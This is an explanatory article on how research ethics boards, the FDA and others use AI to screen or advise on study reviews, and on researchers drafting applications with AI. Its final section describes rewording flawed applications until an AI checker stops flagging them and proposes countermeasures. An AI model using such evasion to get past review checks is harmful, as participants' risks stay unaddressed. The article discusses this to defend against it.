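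Losing investigators may matter more than losing advice. Federal officials needed a three-day visit to learn how little the Johns Hopkins committees discussed. An office of 10 people can make few such visits, so it might take years to discover that a board's members were merely signing off on AI reports.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb ask federal agencies such as OHRP for guidance on AI. In November 2025, Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic of the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research told Kusterbeck that no federal standard governed the use of AI in developing research, so institutions had to set their own limits.

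Professional bodies have started with discussion. AAHRPP held a webinar on using AI to support reviews, and PRIM&R, an organisation for people who work in research oversight, scheduled an online roundtable called "Chat-IRB" for March 2026. Other resources help people review studies of AI. The MRCT Center and WCG, a commercial review company, launched a framework in 2025 for trials in which AI is the experimental treatment, and Harvard Catalyst's *Educational Resources* include a guide to recruiting an AI specialist to a board. In Europe, a group of member states and research organisations released new guidelines on generative AI in research in May 2026. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026) describes them as influential but non-binding.

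The clearest ban applies to grant review rather than ethics review. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health prohibited its grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, because doing so would breach confidentiality. That reason would not apply to a model running on the institution's own secure servers.

WHO describes a national group in New Zealand that reviews proposals to use AI in the public health system, an example of how a public body could vet a tool before anyone relies on it. The group's questionnaire covers eight perspectives, including those of patients, clinicians and Māori, and an internal laboratory can test a tool's accuracy and bias on local data. One proposal was for an algorithm to identify patients likely to die within six months, which is one of the country's conditions for assisted dying. The group found the algorithm feasible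 and potentially accurate, but raised concerns about who would see the prediction and whether clinicians would come to rely on it without realising. The same concern about reliance would apply to an AI tool that advised an ethics committee, however well it scored on tests.

### The FDA's use of AI in product review

The FDA has moved faster than most ethics committees. Hosseini and colleagues cite its 2025 announcement that it had completed a first pilot of AI-assisted scientific review and planned an aggressive rollout across the agency. A summary published alongside Pink Sheet's *WHO Calls For Countries To Regulate Use Of AI In Medicine* quotes an FDA official, Tala Fakhouri, as saying that the agency's AI platform, Elsa, is not guiding regulatory decisions and that its use in the review process had generated many questions.

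The FDA thus takes roughly the same position as WHO, that AI should assist and people should decide. But its experience may not apply well to ethics committees, because the agency employs specialists to review products, while many committee members are volunteers with other jobs. Seah makes a related point to Kusterbeck about doctors, whose medical education helps them question an AI's clinical recommendation. Ethics committee members may have no formal training in ethics to help them question its moral advice.

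### Tools in use, by degree of delegation

UAB's tools cover several stages of an application. One drafts a protocol from the details of a study, and another helps researchers work out which type of review they need. A third, IRBY, checks the application form and all its attachments before submission and flags incomplete or unclear sections. UAB lists the tools as available or coming soon.

A university that supplies both a drafting tool and a checking tool should find out whether they use the same model. Hosseini and colleagues warn that if models from the same company help to prepare and review applications, the reviews could become too favourable. If the drafting tool leaves out whether shelter residents have phones, a checking tool built on the same model may not flag the omission.

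Northeastern University's review office wrote in December 2025 that it uses AI daily to help draft feedback and other materials. A month earlier, Seah said that boards were not using generative AI to support their reviews. Both statements could be true if Northeastern's staff decide what is wrong with an application and AI only helps word their comments. If the AI also suggests what to criticise, it is advising staff on the review itself.

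WCG, a commercial review board, has built eReview Manager, a review system on a platform that uses AI. Sam Srivastava of WCG told Clinical Trials Arena that the system includes questionnaires that take account of the protocol and a quality stage before review. Universities that send studies to WCG also use the system. UC Davis told its researchers about WCG training sessions on it in July 2026.

| Organisation | What the AI does | Degree of delegation |
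|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (grant review, 2023 rule) | Nothing | Banned |
| UAB, with IRBY | Finds incomplete and unclear sections | Screening |
| Univo IRB | Flags matters for staff | Screening |
| WCG | Supports a platform with a quality stage before review | Probably screening |
| App State | Finds inconsistencies and suggests whether a study may be exempt | Screening and some advice |
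| Northeastern University | Helps staff draft feedback | Unclear |
| FDA, with Elsa | Assists staff who review products | Advice at most |
| RHInnO Ethics (Africa) | Summarises trials, identifies issues and suggests a decision | Advice |

None of these organisations says that it lets AI decide whether a study may go ahead. RHInnO comes closest, because its reviewers start with a suggested decision and can simply accept it. App State's suggestion about exemption could affect how closely anyone examines a study, because a researcher who hears that a project is probably exempt may describe it in less detail.

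Competition could move commercial boards further along this scale, because a board that charges for reviews can attract customers by being faster. The critics in Zhao's article worry about this. WHO wants governments to make sure that privately run committees exercise independent judgment. To check this, a government would need to know how often a board's members reject the AI's suggestions, and companies have little reason to publish that figure.

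### Researchers who write applications with AI

Thomas Harter, who chairs the board at Emplify Health-Gundersen, an American health system, told Kusterbeck that some protocols no longer sounded right and did not follow the institution's expected format. Members concluded that AI had written them. The board has since added questions about AI to its application form. Harter thinks a board that detects undisclosed use should ask the team to rewrite the protocol or add a statement of where they used AI.

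Other institutions have chosen different rules:

- Regis College requires researchers to disclose what AI contributed. The lead researcher and an adviser must sign a pledge to follow its policy before they can submit a protocol.
- San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* makes the lead researcher check any consent document that AI helped to write, since it may lack required elements or contradict the protocol.
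- Ohio University's *Guidance on Use of AI for the IRB Submission Process* allows some uses but warns that errors will mean more requests for revision.
- University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* covers AI that collects or analyses data in a study, and expressly leaves out AI that helps a team develop its protocol.

According to Ohio University, AI-written consent forms often tell participants to contact the university's IRB about their rights, when they should contact its director of research compliance. In the shelter trial, a resident with a complaint might have only one chance to borrow a phone, and this small error would lead them to call the wrong office.

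Resnik and colleagues want researchers to disclose their use of language models and take full responsibility for what they submit. Disclosure helps a board decide where to look more carefully, but from a yes-or-no question the board couldn't distinguish a team that had AI simplify the consent form from one that had it write the plan for managing suicide risk. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that researchers could upload the AI's output with the application if the AI did more than define terms, check grammar or improve readability. They admit that boards will often be unable to detect undisclosed use.

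A board might learn more by asking who checked the section on risks, and against which sources. Harter describes researchers who expect the board to catch errors in a protocol, while the board relies on the researchers to ensure the study is sound. The same mutual reliance contributed to the failure at Johns Hopkins. AI gives each side something else to rely on, but having a named person check the risks would interrupt this pattern.

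Funders have a separate concern about originality. In 2025 guidance, the National Institutes of Health said that it does not consider proposals "substantially developed" by AI to be the applicants' original ideas. Originality matters less to an ethics committee, because a copied safeguard protects participants just as well as a new one if the team understands it and carries it out.

### Rewording an application until the warnings stop

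WHO warns that researchers could "game" a review by using the same kind of model as the committee to avoid phrases that the model would flag. The shelter team might replace "homeless adults" with "adults in temporary accommodation" and describe the $400 as "compensation in line with similar trials". Both phrases could be accurate, but the risks would be the same.

Describing a flaw in several different ways makes it more likely that one description will get past a model. If each description has an independent 10% chance of getting past, the chance that at least one of 10 succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because researchers who keep editing until the warnings disappear may believe they have fixed the problem.

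But a tool like IRBY saves everyone time by letting researchers check their own drafts, and keeping the checker secret would lose that benefit. A committee could instead screen the final version with a different model, and ask the team to submit the warnings it received from the first one and explain what it changed in response. If the team had responded to a warning about suicide risk only by changing the wording, rather than by giving participants phones, for example, a committee member could ask why.
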